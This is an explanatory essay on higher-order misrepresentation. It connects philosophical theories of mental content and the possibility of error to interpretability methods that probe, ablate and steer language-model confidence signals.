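# Higher-order misrepresentation: testing whether a signal is about an internal state by whether it can get that state wrong

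## What does it mean for one internal state to be about another?

Higher-order misrepresentation occurs when one state of a mind or machine represents another of its states inaccurately. A man who sincerely believes he is calm while he is seething has a false belief about his own mood. Philosophers of mind have argued over such cases for decades, largely because one family of theories makes consciousness depend on mental states about other mental states. Machine learning researchers have since met the same problem in large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants. These models produce outputs that look like comments on their own processing, such as a confidence of 90% or a statement that something odd is going on inside. It is hard to tell whether such an output is about the model's internal states or merely correlates with them. One way to find out is to ask whether the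 output could misrepresent an internal state, then alter that state and see how the output responds.

### Content and information

A state is about something when it has content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes representations as the parts of a cognitive system that stand for something else, and their content as what they stand for. A state's content determines when the state is right or wrong. For example, someone who sees a shape in the street and judges that a cab is approaching is wrong if the shape is a delivery van. The physical thing that has the content, such as a pattern of firing neurons, is called the vehicle. Researchers can study a vehicle in detail without knowing its content, or whether it has any.

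Carrying information about something is a weaker relation than representing it. On the usual definition, A carries information about B if A makes B more probable: $P(B \mid A) > P(B)$. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age. But as the encyclopedia points out, nothing in the tree uses the rings, and it is awkward to think of them as representing anything to the tree. A tree that has survived severe droughts may have fewer rings than years, but if someone counts the rings and announces the wrong age, the tree hasn't made that mistake.

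Information also differs from aboutness because it is symmetric. $P(B \mid A) > P(B)$ holds exactly when $P(A \mid B) > P(A)$, so a tree's age carries information about its rings just as the rings do about its age. Representation is not symmetric, since a thought about a cab does not make the cab about the thought. A signal also carries information about everything correlated with it, whereas representational content is narrower. Ring counts, for example, make some planting dates and histories of drought more probable, as well as some ages.

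A first-order state is about something other than the system's own states, while a higher-order state is about another internal state of the same system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* contrasts a percept with the content *red* and a further state with the content *experience of red*. The percept is about a colour, and the further state is about the percept. A system can have one without the other. Higher-order theorists cite the absent-minded driver who "comes to" after miles on automatic pilot. He must have been seeing the road, or he would have crashed, yet he was apparently unaware of seeing it. A state is higher-order because of its content, regardless of where it sits in the system or how early it arises.

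### How experimenters read and change a model's states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for examining such networks, write the work of one layer as

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + A(x_l) + F(x_l + A(x_l))$$

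Here $x_l$ is the state on arrival at layer $l$. The attention step $A$ brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step $F$ transforms each token's list separately. Each layer therefore adds to a running total and passes it on. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights, which the developer sets in training, stay the same. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

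Researchers have a rough picture of how a language model produces a factual answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work that divides the process into three steps. Given the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", early layers build up a representation of Obama's many attributes at the tokens for his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt. Upper layers then extract the attribute the prompt calls for, making "Honolulu" the likely next word.

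An experimenter can read a model's internal state with a probe. She runs the model on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, labels each record (for example, by whether the model's answer was correct), and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, this shows only that the activations carry information about the label. The experimenter chose the label and built the classifier, and as Zhang and colleagues warn, high accuracy does not show that the model itself uses the labeled property.

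To learn what a state does, the experimenter has to change it. Ablation removes a component or a pattern, either by setting its activations to zero or by replacing them with their average over many inputs. Using the average often disrupts the model less, since later layers may never receive all-zero activations in normal operation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) averages over 50 trials on which the model was confident and 50 on which it was not, which removes whatever distinguishes the two groups and leaves the rest roughly intact.

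In injection, or steering, she adds a pattern instead. She might take the typical difference between activations on texts that involve a concept and texts that do not, and add it to the running total while the model processes an unrelated prompt. In a third method, patching, she copies activations from one run into another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate patching with a classic experiment on the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. The researchers scrambled the tokens for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer favoured "Seattle", then restored the original activations one location at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back.

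These interventions all use the same measurement. Let $F$ be the output of interest and $o$ the internal state. The experimenter holds the input fixed and compares $F$ when $o$ takes its natural value with $F$ when she forces $o$ to another value. A signal *follows* a state if changing the state in this way changes the signal to match.

### The capital of Australia

Suppose an experimenter asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model outputs "Canberra". In the upper layers, the activations at the end of the question already make "Canberra" the most likely continuation. This pattern of activations is the answer state. If it has content at all, it is a first-order state, because it is about a country and its seat of government. The experimenter also finds another quantity, which tends to be high when the model answers well and is 0.9 in this case. This report calls that quantity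 the "signal", a neutral word, because what it is about is in dispute.

Real models have several such quantities, including the percentage a model outputs when asked how sure it is and the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Kumaran and colleagues traced a third in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to the line break directly after the answer, where the model has not yet processed any request for a rating. These quantities need not agree. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed four of them through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The stated confidence fell as the user kept writing, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while the probability of the answer's wording often rose on the same turns. The output of a probe Tran trained to detect correct answers rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it stuck to a wrong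 one. The fourth measure, the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true, barely moved unless the user pushed a wrong answer. The probe result found some support in a second model but did not hold up for new questions on four others. Still, a researcher who reports "the model's confidence" has to specify which quantity she means.

A signal at 0.9 might have the content *this question is familiar*, meaning that questions of this kind appeared often in the training data. It would then be about the input. It might instead have the content *my answer state is strong*, meaning that "Canberra" is far ahead of rivals such as "Sydney". It would then be about the answer state, which would make it a higher-order state. Or it might have the content *Canberra is the capital*, with a degree of assurance attached. It would then be a first-order state about Australia,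 like the answer state itself.

In the ordinary case all three contents are true, so we can't tell from the value 0.9 which one the signal has. When something goes wrong, some of them can be true while others are false. In each row of the table the signal is high, and each cell shows whether a signal with that content would be correct.

| Situation | *This question is familiar* | *My answer state is strong* | *The answer given is the capital* |
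|---|---|---|---|
| Common question, strong state for Canberra | right | right | right |
| Wording almost absent from the training data, strong state for Canberra | wrong | right | right |
| Common question, Canberra barely ahead of Sydney | right | wrong | right |
| Common question, strong state for Sydney | right | right | wrong |

The world can also change while the model stays the same. If Australia moved its capital to Melbourne, a signal with the content *Canberra is the capital* would become false, but a signal about familiarity or about the answer state would be as accurate as before.

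A single wrong answer does not refute a signal of 0.9, because the signal is a matter of degree. If the signal is about the world, the natural standard is that nine in ten answers at that level should be correct. If it is about the answer state, 0.9 has to match a degree of strength on a scale that someone has to define. The table treats the signal as simply high or low, which is enough to show the differences.

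All the situations in the table are plausible. Strong wrong answers are common enough that Cheang and colleagues gave them their own category. For example, "Obama" and "Chicago" occur together so often in text that a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". On 12,293 factual prompts, the open model Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 wrong ones that relied heavily on such an association. The model's internal processing was very similar in both cases. Methods that detect errors from internal signals scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on these wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.86 and 0.93 on wrong answers with no strong association behind them. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal states mainly reflect recall, not truth.

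There is good evidence for what these states carry information about, but it does not settle what any signal is about. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and a signal is high for the answer "Sydney". The signal is right if its content is *my answer state is strong* and wrong if its content is *Sydney is the capital*, and the same data fit both interpretations.

Weak answer states are easy to find too. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) had a model answer each question 20 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counted the correct answers. A model that answers "Canberra" eleven times and "Sydney" nine times knows the fact much less firmly than one that answers "Canberra" every time, though a single answer from each may look the same. The paper used this count to test whether the activations just after an answer carry information beyond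 how well the model knows the question in general.

A confidence-like signal can exist before a model has begun to answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on activations taken after the model had processed a question but before it had produced a word. In three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted whether the coming answer would be correct better than the models' own stated predictions did. This fits the view that such signals are about the question, for example how familiar it is. The evidence is not conclusive, because the answer state may already be forming at that point and the probe may be detecting that.

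Kumaran and colleagues give the standard definition of confidence, a model's estimate that its answer is correct. This refers to both something the model produced and a fact about the world, so it does not settle which of them confidence is about. They also distinguish first-order from second-order accounts of confidence, but in a different sense from the one above. On their first-order account, confidence is a direct readout of the probabilities that produced the answer. On their second-order account, a partly separate computation evaluates the answer. Both accounts describe how the estimate is produced, not what it is about. A separate computation that checks how well "Canberra" fits the question could still produce a state that is about Australia and not about the model.

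### Why receiving a state is not enough

The network computes the confidence signal from the answer state, but that alone does not make the signal about the answer state. As the layer equation shows, every layer after the first takes the previous layer's output as its input. If taking in a state were enough to be about it, layer 26 would be about layer 25, layer 25 about layer 24, and so on. Every network with more than one layer would then be full of higher-order states, and the term would no longer distinguish some internal states from others.

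*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) disputes some recent claims that language models can observe their own states. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review gets its verdict from its hidden states, but nobody concludes that it is inspecting its own representations of sentiment. For a state to be second-order in the paper's sense, its content has to concern another state or process. The paper compares this with reflection in programming. Any program works with its stored data, but a reflective program can also check what that data is, such as its type or structure, and use the result to decide what to do next. A language model always uses its hidden states, but it is unclear whether it ever represents them as its own states. The paper does not offer a direct test for this, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

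One question is whether being about a state requires being able to get it wrong. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes a robust notion of representation that allows for misrepresentation. If that notion is the relevant one, a signal that could never be wrong about the answer state would not be about that state.

A mismatch between a signal and an internal state is misrepresentation only if the signal is about that state. Suppose an experimenter ablates the Canberra answer state without changing the question, and the signal stays at 0.9. If the signal is about that state, it is now wrong, and this is higher-order misrepresentation. If it is about the question, or about Australia, it is as accurate as it was before.

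## Must a state be able to be wrong in order to be about anything?

Many philosophers think a state must be able to be wrong in order to be about anything. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sums up the view as "no possibility of misrepresentation, no representing". The reasoning is that a representation of cats has to exclude some things. If someone could apply it to a dog without making a mistake, its content would be something wider than *cat*, such as *animal*. A state that could never be wrong seems to rule nothing out, so it's hard to see what it could be about.

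### Why information leaves no room for error

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build content out of information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On the weak notion of information in the previous section, a state only has to make something more probable. Dretske required certainty. As Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, writes the condition, an internal state $N$ indicates a state of affairs $F$ only if

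$$P(F \mid N) = 1$$

If $N$ occurs while $F$ is absent, the probability of $F$ given $N$ is below 1. In that case $N$ did not indicate $F$, so an indication can never be false.

The weak notion does not explain how a state can be wrong. If a state only makes something more probable, it does not misrepresent anything when that thing turns out to be false. Tree rings that suggest the wrong age are an example. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information from representation by purpose. Information is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so it is always true, whereas a thing represents what it is meant to represent, which can be false.

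The difficulty goes deeper than a missing category for mistakes. Suppose a woman has an internal state that occurs when she sees a horse. It also occurs now and then when she sees a cow through her window on a dark night. The natural description is that she mistakes the cow for a horse. But say the state has occurred 100 times, 95 times because of horses and five times because of cows in the dark. Then

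$$P(\text{horse} \mid \text{state}) = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{horse or cow on a dark night} \mid \text{state}) = 1$$

A theory that requires certainty has to give the state the content *horse or cow on a dark night*, and on that reading she was right all 100 times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory turns every apparent error into another "or" in the content. The problem also affects theories on which a state represents whatever causes it. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that explaining how a state can be wrong and explaining what it is about are not separate tasks. Saying that the woman was wrong about the cow implies that her state was about horses.

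### What functions add

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske made the capacity for error central and proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Such a state can be wrong because a thing can fail to perform its function. Feser (2010) illustrates the idea with a faulty doorbell. When it rings by itself, we still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the doorbell's function is to indicate that. But people give the doorbell its function, and an explanation of content can't rely on people who already have thoughts. Dretske therefore looked for functions in nature, such as those that arise from an organism's biological needs.

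Most theories of this kind tie functions to history. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin because natural selection favoured glands that did so, and a damaged gland keeps that function even if it can no longer secrete any. Similarly, the woman's state has the function of indicating horses if she acquired or kept it because it helped her deal with horses. A cow on a dark night can then trigger the state without becoming part of its content, and when this happens she mistakes the cow for a horse.

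Dretske's appeal to learning works only if the learning history singles out horses, and Buckner argues that this leads to a dilemma. If the state had to correlate perfectly with horses during learning, its content is definite, but the learner can make mistakes only later, in a different environment. Real learners make mistakes while they learn, and people keep refining their concepts for decades, so there may never have been a period of perfect correlation. If a looser correlation is enough, the learner can make mistakes from the start, but too many things correlate loosely with the state. Buckner's example is a state that makes a bird peck. While the bird was learning, the state correlated to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks. If its content is *speck*, a bird that pecks at drifting ash has made no mistake. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a critique of Fodor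 and Dretske, likewise argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

Functions make error possible, but how much error there is depends on how one describes the function. This matters for any test based on error, because two researchers who describe a state's function differently will disagree about when that state is wrong.

### Three strengths of the condition

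"A state must be able to be wrong" can mean at least three things. The *token condition* requires that this particular state, with the content it has, could have been false. The *type condition* requires only that states of the same type can be false. The *detection condition* requires that the system could, in principle, find out that the state was false.

Beliefs in necessary truths are a good test of the token condition, because people clearly have such beliefs and they could not have been false. Suppose one pupil believes that 91 is prime and another believes that it isn't. The second pupil is right, because 91 = 7 × 13, and her belief could not have been false. On the token condition, the mistaken pupil therefore has a belief about 91 and the correct pupil doesn't. That can't be right, since they are disagreeing about the same number. It doesn't help to reply that the pattern of neurons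 behind the correct belief could have been false if it had meant something else. The same is true of any pattern, including the rings in a tree, so this version of the condition excludes nothing.

The type condition does better, provided that one chooses the type sensibly. If the type contains only beliefs that 91 is not prime, none of its members can be false. If it contains every state the pupil has, some are bound to be false, and everything passes. The natural choice is a type made up of states that come from the same ability and that she uses in the same way. She might have slipped when dividing and come to believe that 91 is prime, which would be a false belief of the same type, so her actual belief passes. Here we have to imagine a change in the belief, because the arithmetical fact cannot change. With most beliefs we can imagine a change in either. A cat might leave the mat while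 I go on believing that it is there, or I might lose track of a cat that never moved.

The older encyclopedia entry allows that there may be exceptions, such as a representation with the content *something or nothing*, which is correct whatever one applies it to. The type condition can allow for this if the thinker built the representation out of others that can be wrong. A creature whose only representation was *something or nothing* would fail the condition, and it seems doubtful that such a creature represents anything. Thoughts that cannot be false of one's own states raise a further problem, since the thinking itself seems to make them immune to error.

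Buckner defends a version of the detection condition, on which content depends on an agent's ability to detect its own misrepresentations of the world. Suppose the woman's state leads her to expect a neigh, but she hears a moo. She registers the failed prediction and becomes a little less likely to repeat the mistake. The content of her state is whatever this kind of learning tends to make it track better over time. Since the corrections make cows less likely to trigger the state, its content is *horse*. This deals with the disjunction problem more neatly than an appeal to history does, because the cows that triggered the state in the past no longer count towards its content. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, also requires that an error be a failure within the system's own organisation, and not only in an observer's judgement.

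The correct pupil's belief contains no falsehood to detect, so the detection condition also has to apply to types. A pupil who can check her answer by division then passes, but one who memorised a list of primes and has no way to check it fails, though she seems to have beliefs about 91 too. She could ask a teacher, but whether that counts depends on how much "in principle" allows. Neither Buckner nor Wu claims that all representation requires detection. Buckner's account is for flexible learners, and he leaves room for simpler kinds of content that arise from natural selection or basic conditioning. Wu accepts that weaker notions of representation may be legitimate elsewhere. Detection is too demanding as a general condition on being about something, and the type condition is the most plausible of the three.

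### The criterion applied to language models

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into criteria for neural networks. She considers a system $S$ that performs a task $D$, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. For each input $s$, the network produces an activation vector $h(s)$, and $h(D)$ is the pattern of these vectors across the whole task. Harding suggests that the pattern represents a property $Z$ of the inputs, such as a word's part of speech, if it meets three criteria:

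- Information: $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it should be possible, at least in principle, for $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for some input $s$.

A researcher can check for information about $Z$ with a probe. To check whether the model uses that information, she can ablate only that information and see whether the output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, Harding proposes interventions that make the later layers process the input as if it had a different value of $Z$.

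Harding includes misrepresentation in her account because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In her hypothetical example, BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion may be wrong, but it only makes sense if the model's activations can represent a noun as a verb. On Harding's account, a representation is incorrect if the later layers, interacting with it in the usual way, process the input as though it had a property that it lacks.

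Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps conditions similar to information and use but does not require that a state be able to misrepresent. Yetman holds that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary.

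Yetman argues that misrepresentation does not belong on a list of criteria for identifying representations, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. A driver who has an accurate map of Toronto but lines up the compass rose the wrong way round, and turns right only half the time the map indicates a right turn, will reliably fail. Another driver, whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, gets around well by staying on the highways. Accurate representations can therefore lead to failure and inaccurate ones to success, depending on how the system uses them.

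The maps show that an inaccurate representation can still lead to success, which Harding doesn't deny. She writes that an incorrect representation will typically, though not always, make performance worse, and her definition of incorrectness refers to the usual way of using the representation. The driver with the reversed compass rose isn't using the map in the usual way, and the other driver never relies on the parts that are wrong. Yetman also has to call most of the second map incorrect to describe the case at all. If it made no sense to call a sheet of paper wrong about Toronto's streets, we would have no reason to call it a map of them, and neither example gives us such a reason.

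Yetman also argues that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false, but this counts only against the token condition. Calling a belief knowledge implies that it is true. If the facts had been different, the same person might have had the same belief, but it would have been false and therefore not knowledge.

Yetman is more convincing on the narrower question of what a researcher needs to check. If a state carries information about a feature, and the model's robust behaviour concerning that feature is mediated by the state, that is strong evidence that the state represents something. It isn't obvious that the misrepresentation criterion adds anything to this. But Yetman's conditions don't settle what the state represents. The woman's state carries information about horses, and about horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights, and it guides her behaviour toward both. The encyclopedia distinguishes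 whether a state represents anything from what it represents. Yetman's conditions mainly answer the first question, and the paper is explicitly neutral about what language models represent. The possibility of error matters most for the second question, because when a state is wrong depends on what it represents.

### Could a state be wrong every time?

In the cases so far, mistakes are exceptions, but Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that a state might be wrong all the time. Suppose objects don't have the kind of colours we seem to see, only surfaces that reflect light in different proportions. Then everyone who sees a tomato as red makes the same mistake every time. By her definition, a representation reliably misrepresents a property if it attributes the property to objects, most or all of those objects lack it, and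 the same error recurs in the same kinds of circumstances.

She compares this to the SAT, an American college admissions test. Some critics say it predicts college success poorly, though it gives the same person roughly the same score each time. If they are right, the test reliably measures something, such as hours of preparation, but not what it is supposed to measure. Similarly, a state that reliably misrepresents tracks one thing but represents another.

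Mendelovici argues against tracking theories, such as Dretske's, which explain representation in terms of detecting, carrying information about, or correlating with things in the world. On these theories, a state represents whatever it tracks in certain favourable conditions, which allows for the occasional mistake about a cow. The state therefore can't be wrong in those conditions, so any error requires something else to have gone wrong too, such as poor light or a changed environment. In Mendelovici's colour case, the state can be wrong without anything else having gone wrong.

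Some tracking theories define the favourable conditions as those in which a state helps its owner survive or flourish. But colour experiences would be very useful even if they were false. If you always see your car as red, you can find it in a car park by looking for red, whether or not it really is red. If sugary things taste sweet and many toxic things taste bitter, the difference in taste helps people choose what to eat, even if nothing is really sweet or bitter. These theories therefore have to count these useful experiences as correct.

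Theories that appeal to what helped our ancestors have the same difficulty, since the errors would have been just as useful to them. Such a theory could allow for reliable error if the world once contained colours and then lost them, but the error would be temporary. Our colour states would now help us because they track reflectance, so our descendants' states would come to represent reflectance and be correct again.

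Jerry Fodor proposed a different kind of tracking theory. On his view, a state that both horses and cows trigger is about horses if cows trigger it only because horses do, while horses would still trigger it if cows didn't. In the colour case, nothing is red, so redness never triggers the experience of red. Reflectance triggers it anyway, which suggests that the link with reflectance doesn't depend on a link with redness. Fodor could reply that a law connects redness to the experience even though nothing red exists, but Mendelovici finds it implausible that such a law would be stronger than the one we observe between reflectance and the experience.

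A tracking theorist could deny that colour experiences are mistaken and say that they correctly represent reflectance. Mendelovici recognises this option but argues that a theory of representation shouldn't settle in advance whether objects have the colours we see, because that is a question about objects.

This argument is more persuasive when we have some independent idea of what a state represents. We have one for colour, since we know how red things look to us, but we may not have one for a model's confidence signal. Suppose the signal is high for every familiar question, whether the answer state is strong or weak. One researcher might say that it consistently misrepresents weak answer states as strong, and another that it correctly represents familiarity. Tracking theories support the second interpretation. If Mendelovici is right, the first could still be correct, but defending it would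 require evidence about the signal's content that doesn't come from what the signal tracks.

### Wrong by whose standard?

With language models, it is also unclear where the standard of correctness comes from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of text, and much of that text is false. Suppose a model is continuing the transcript of a quiz in which one contestant gets everything wrong, and the host asks him for the capital of Australia. The model may predict the transcript well by answering "Sydney", even though that answer is wrong.

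*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who study the internals of neural networks, discusses this objection. One speaker, Steve, compares a model that outputs "the earth is flat" to a false article on Wikipedia. The article is wrong because people read it as a description of the world. A theory of content is supposed to explain how a system can be wrong "by its own lights", without an outside interpreter. Steve suggests that the model is, by its own lights, doing a good job of predicting tokens.

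The other speaker, John, tries an answer based on function, with training in the role of evolution. If training shaped an activation vector to be active when horses are present, the vector represents horses, even when a cow activates it. Researchers would then have to look at what training selected for as well as what the vector correlates with. John isn't sure this approach is right. The approach also faces the dilemma about Dretske's functions, because training may have shaped the vector in response to several things that usually occur together.

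A commenter on the dialogue prefers to look at the predictions that follow from a state. Suppose the horse state leads someone to expect a horse when she shines a torch out of the window. If she sees a cow, she was wrong. But if she expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, perhaps the state meant *horse or cow at night*. This is close to Buckner's view, but it requires only that a bad prediction could follow, not that the system could learn from it.

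These replies show that next-token prediction does allow for error. A model that treats a noun as a verb will tend to make worse predictions, so a state inside it can be wrong about the text. But the standard doesn't clearly allow for error about Australia. In the quiz, "Sydney" is a bad prediction if the contestant then says "Melbourne", whichever city is actually the capital.

Developers usually go on to train models for other goals, such as giving answers that people judge to be good, and this may add a different standard of correctness. Harding notes that this complicates saying what a model's task is, because the stages of training have different objectives. She also cites Mollo and Millière's suggestion that current tuning methods encourage models to perform tasks that involve the world and not only text. If so, "Sydney" could be wrong about Australia by a standard that helped to shape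 the model. Harding avoids the issue by specifying the task in advance, which makes her notion of representation relative to that task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should explain all of someone's journeys through the city, not just the route from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. That is a fair complaint about generality, but without a task Harding would have no standard of correctness, and Yetman doesn't supply another.

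In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and ask what has to be added to information before error is possible. Their example is someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's visual states still carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, so information alone gives no reason to say that the visual system has misrepresented anything.

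One way to make room for error is to ask what information is useful for. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responds to such outlets exactly as it does to faces. Judged by information alone, the area represents *face or outlet*, which is the disjunction problem again. But if the task is to identify other people, the response to the outlet is a mistake. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a lot depends on how one describes the task. They also point out that false alarms can be useful, since an animal that often flees from harmless noises may be better off than one that sometimes ignores a predator. So we can use the task to work out what a state is about without assuming that the state is more useful when it is true.

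The other way is to ask what format the information is in. Suppose the brain responds differently to faces and outlets, but only a complex calculation could tell the responses apart, and the next stage of processing can only do a simple one. That stage will then classify some outlets as faces. Baker and colleagues suggest that we can count these errors as misrepresentations, but it is less clear that the state itself is wrong. As with Yetman's reversed compass rose, the information may be accurate and the next stage may be misreading it. The answer depends on whether the state's content is determined by the information it contains or by what the rest of the system can do with it.

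The same choices affect what the signal in the Canberra example is about. If training rewarded a model when its stated confidence matched how often its answers were right, then on a functional account the signal's function is to indicate whether the answer is correct, and its content is about Australia. The signal would have the function of indicating the strength of the answer state only if it had been useful because it matched that state. It is not obvious why training a model to predict human text would give a signal that function, since the people who wrote the text were not describing the model's internal states.

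## Can a state be about another state and be unable to get it wrong?

The type condition requires only that states of the same type can be false, but some thoughts about one's own thinking, such as Descartes's "I am thinking", seem to violate even that. Nobody can think it falsely, because thinking it makes it true, yet it seems to be about the thinker's own thinking. If examples like this hold up, a signal in a language model could be about the model's answer state without being able to get that state wrong.

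### Thoughts that make themselves true

The philosopher Tyler Burge drew attention to longer thoughts of the same kind, such as "I am now thinking that water is wet". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares having such a thought to writing it down. Nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet", and likewise nobody can have the whole thought without having the thought inside it. The whole thought is true as long as the inner one is occurring, so it is true whenever anyone has it. Burge calls such judgments self-verifying.

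Self-verification works only for "thinking" in the thin sense of having a thought in mind. "I believe that water is wet" does not verify itself, since someone could run through that sentence in her head while doubting that water is wet. Thoughts about the past don't verify themselves either. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* discusses a case from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, in which Smith unknowingly moves to a planet just like Earth except that another liquid, twater, takes the place of water. After some years there, his "water" thoughts are about twater. His judgments about what he is thinking now are still true, because whichever liquid the inner thought is about, the whole thought is about it too. But suppose someone tells Smith that he has moved back and forth several times, without saying when. He can no longer tell whether he was thinking about water or twater last year, and if he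 guesses, he may be wrong.

A defender of the type condition can reply that thoughts related to the self-verifying one can be false. Smith uses the same concepts to think about his past thoughts and about other people's, and he can be wrong about both. Similarly, someone who says "I am speaking" aloud cannot be wrong, but the sentence is still about speaking, and "he is speaking" can be false.

The reply depends on counting these thoughts as one type, since a type that contained only present-tense thoughts of Burge's form could have no false members. But a creature that had only those thoughts would put "I am thinking that" in front of every thought and never apply "thinking" to its past or to another creature. The prefix would make no difference to anything the creature did, and it is hard to see why we should call the result a thought about thinking. Our own present-tense thoughts are about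 thinking because we can also use the concept of thinking in cases where we might be wrong.

The encyclopedia's supplement notes that critics have also asked whether a self-verifying judgment amounts to knowledge. That question is about how much credit the thinker deserves, and the thought could be about her thinking whether or not it counts as knowledge.

### Being right and seeming right

Wittgenstein describes a related problem in section 258 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. A man decides to write "S" in his diary every day that he has a certain sensation. He can't define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation and resolves to use the sign for it. A week later he has a sensation that strikes him as the same one, and writes "S" again. Nothing distinguishes being right about this from seeming right to himself. Wittgenstein writes that one would like to say "whatever is going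 to seem right to me is right", but that this only means we can't talk about "right" here.

The remark does not rule out self-verifying thoughts, such as Burge's case of a person who thinks that she is thinking that water is wet, even though she is always right. In the diary, nothing apart from the man's impression settles whether today's sensation is S, so his judgment has no standard to meet. Her judgment does have a standard, which is whether she is thinking that water is wet, and a friend who made the same judgment about her could be mistaken. She always meets the standard because, in making the judgment, she thinks that water is wet.

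A researcher can end up in the diarist's position with a neural network. If she defines a model's confidence as the value of a certain signal, the signal can be neither right nor wrong about that confidence, because there is nothing separate for it to match. To say that the signal represents the strength of an answer state, she needs another way to measure that strength.

### When believing helps to make it so

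Sydney Shoemaker rejected the idea that introspection is a kind of inner perception, in which people observe their mental states as they might observe a chair. He argued that a rational person who understands what belief is could not be blind to her own beliefs. On constitutive accounts of self-knowledge, of which his is the best known, believing that one has a belief partly makes it true that one has it, and the two beliefs are not separate states connected by a detector.

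Suppose a woman believes that she believes the ice on a pond will hold. She will tell her friends that it will hold, plan to walk across, and choose her clothes on the assumption that it will. Doing these things is a large part of believing that the ice will hold, so she can't easily be wrong about whether she believes it.

Error is still possible, though, because believing that you have a belief only partly makes it so. A man may sincerely believe that he believes flying is safe, yet take overnight trains to avoid flying and refuse to let his children fly. He seems to be wrong about his own belief. To rule out such cases, a constitutive account would have to hold that his opinion about his belief outweighs everything else he does.

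Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* describes Shoemaker's position in more causal terms. On this reading, being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, and this belief counts as knowledge because the mechanism is reliable. But if one state produces another, there are two states, and a reliable mechanism can still sometimes fail. Zakharova accepts that the content of an introspective judgment can be false, as when someone takes anger for hunger. Therefore, only an extreme form of the constitutive account is a counterexample to the type condition, and there are good reasons to doubt that form.

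### Quoting a mental state

Most higher-order theories of consciousness treat a conscious state and the higher-order state about it as separate, so the two can be mismatched. Some philosophers have tried to make a mismatch impossible by building one state into the other, much as a quotation contains the word it quotes.

Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, proposes a mental frame of the form THE STATE <blank>. A woman's visual system represents a white swan, at first without her being conscious of it. A higher-order state then forms, with the visual state itself, rather than a description of it, filling the blank. Because there is no description that could be inaccurate, Picciuto concludes that higher-order misrepresentation is "theoretically impossible". The quoted state must be a constituent of the state that quotes it, but he doesn't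 claim that one brain state literally sits inside another. Writers could likewise have marked quotation by underlining words instead of putting them inside quotation marks.

Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, uses a similar frame, 'This state is present: "___"'. His example is reporting what Florence said in an argument. The speaker can repeat her words, play a recording, or ask her to say them again, but each of these reports is separate from the original. With a time machine, the speaker could go back and point to Florence's utterance as she made it. He could not then misreport her, because her own words would be part of his report. Nor can the frame report something that isn't there, because, Coleman says, it is not a thought at all when the blank is empty.

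Coleman's theory threatens the condition less than it seems to, because he accepts a version of the condition himself. He writes that representation entails possible misrepresentation, at least if science can explain representation. Since his frame can't get the sensory state wrong, he concludes that it displays the state rather than representing it. He still holds that the frame makes a person aware *of* that state, because something can be the object of a thought by being contained in it. He compares this to a picture frame, which needs no convention to connect it with the picture it encloses.

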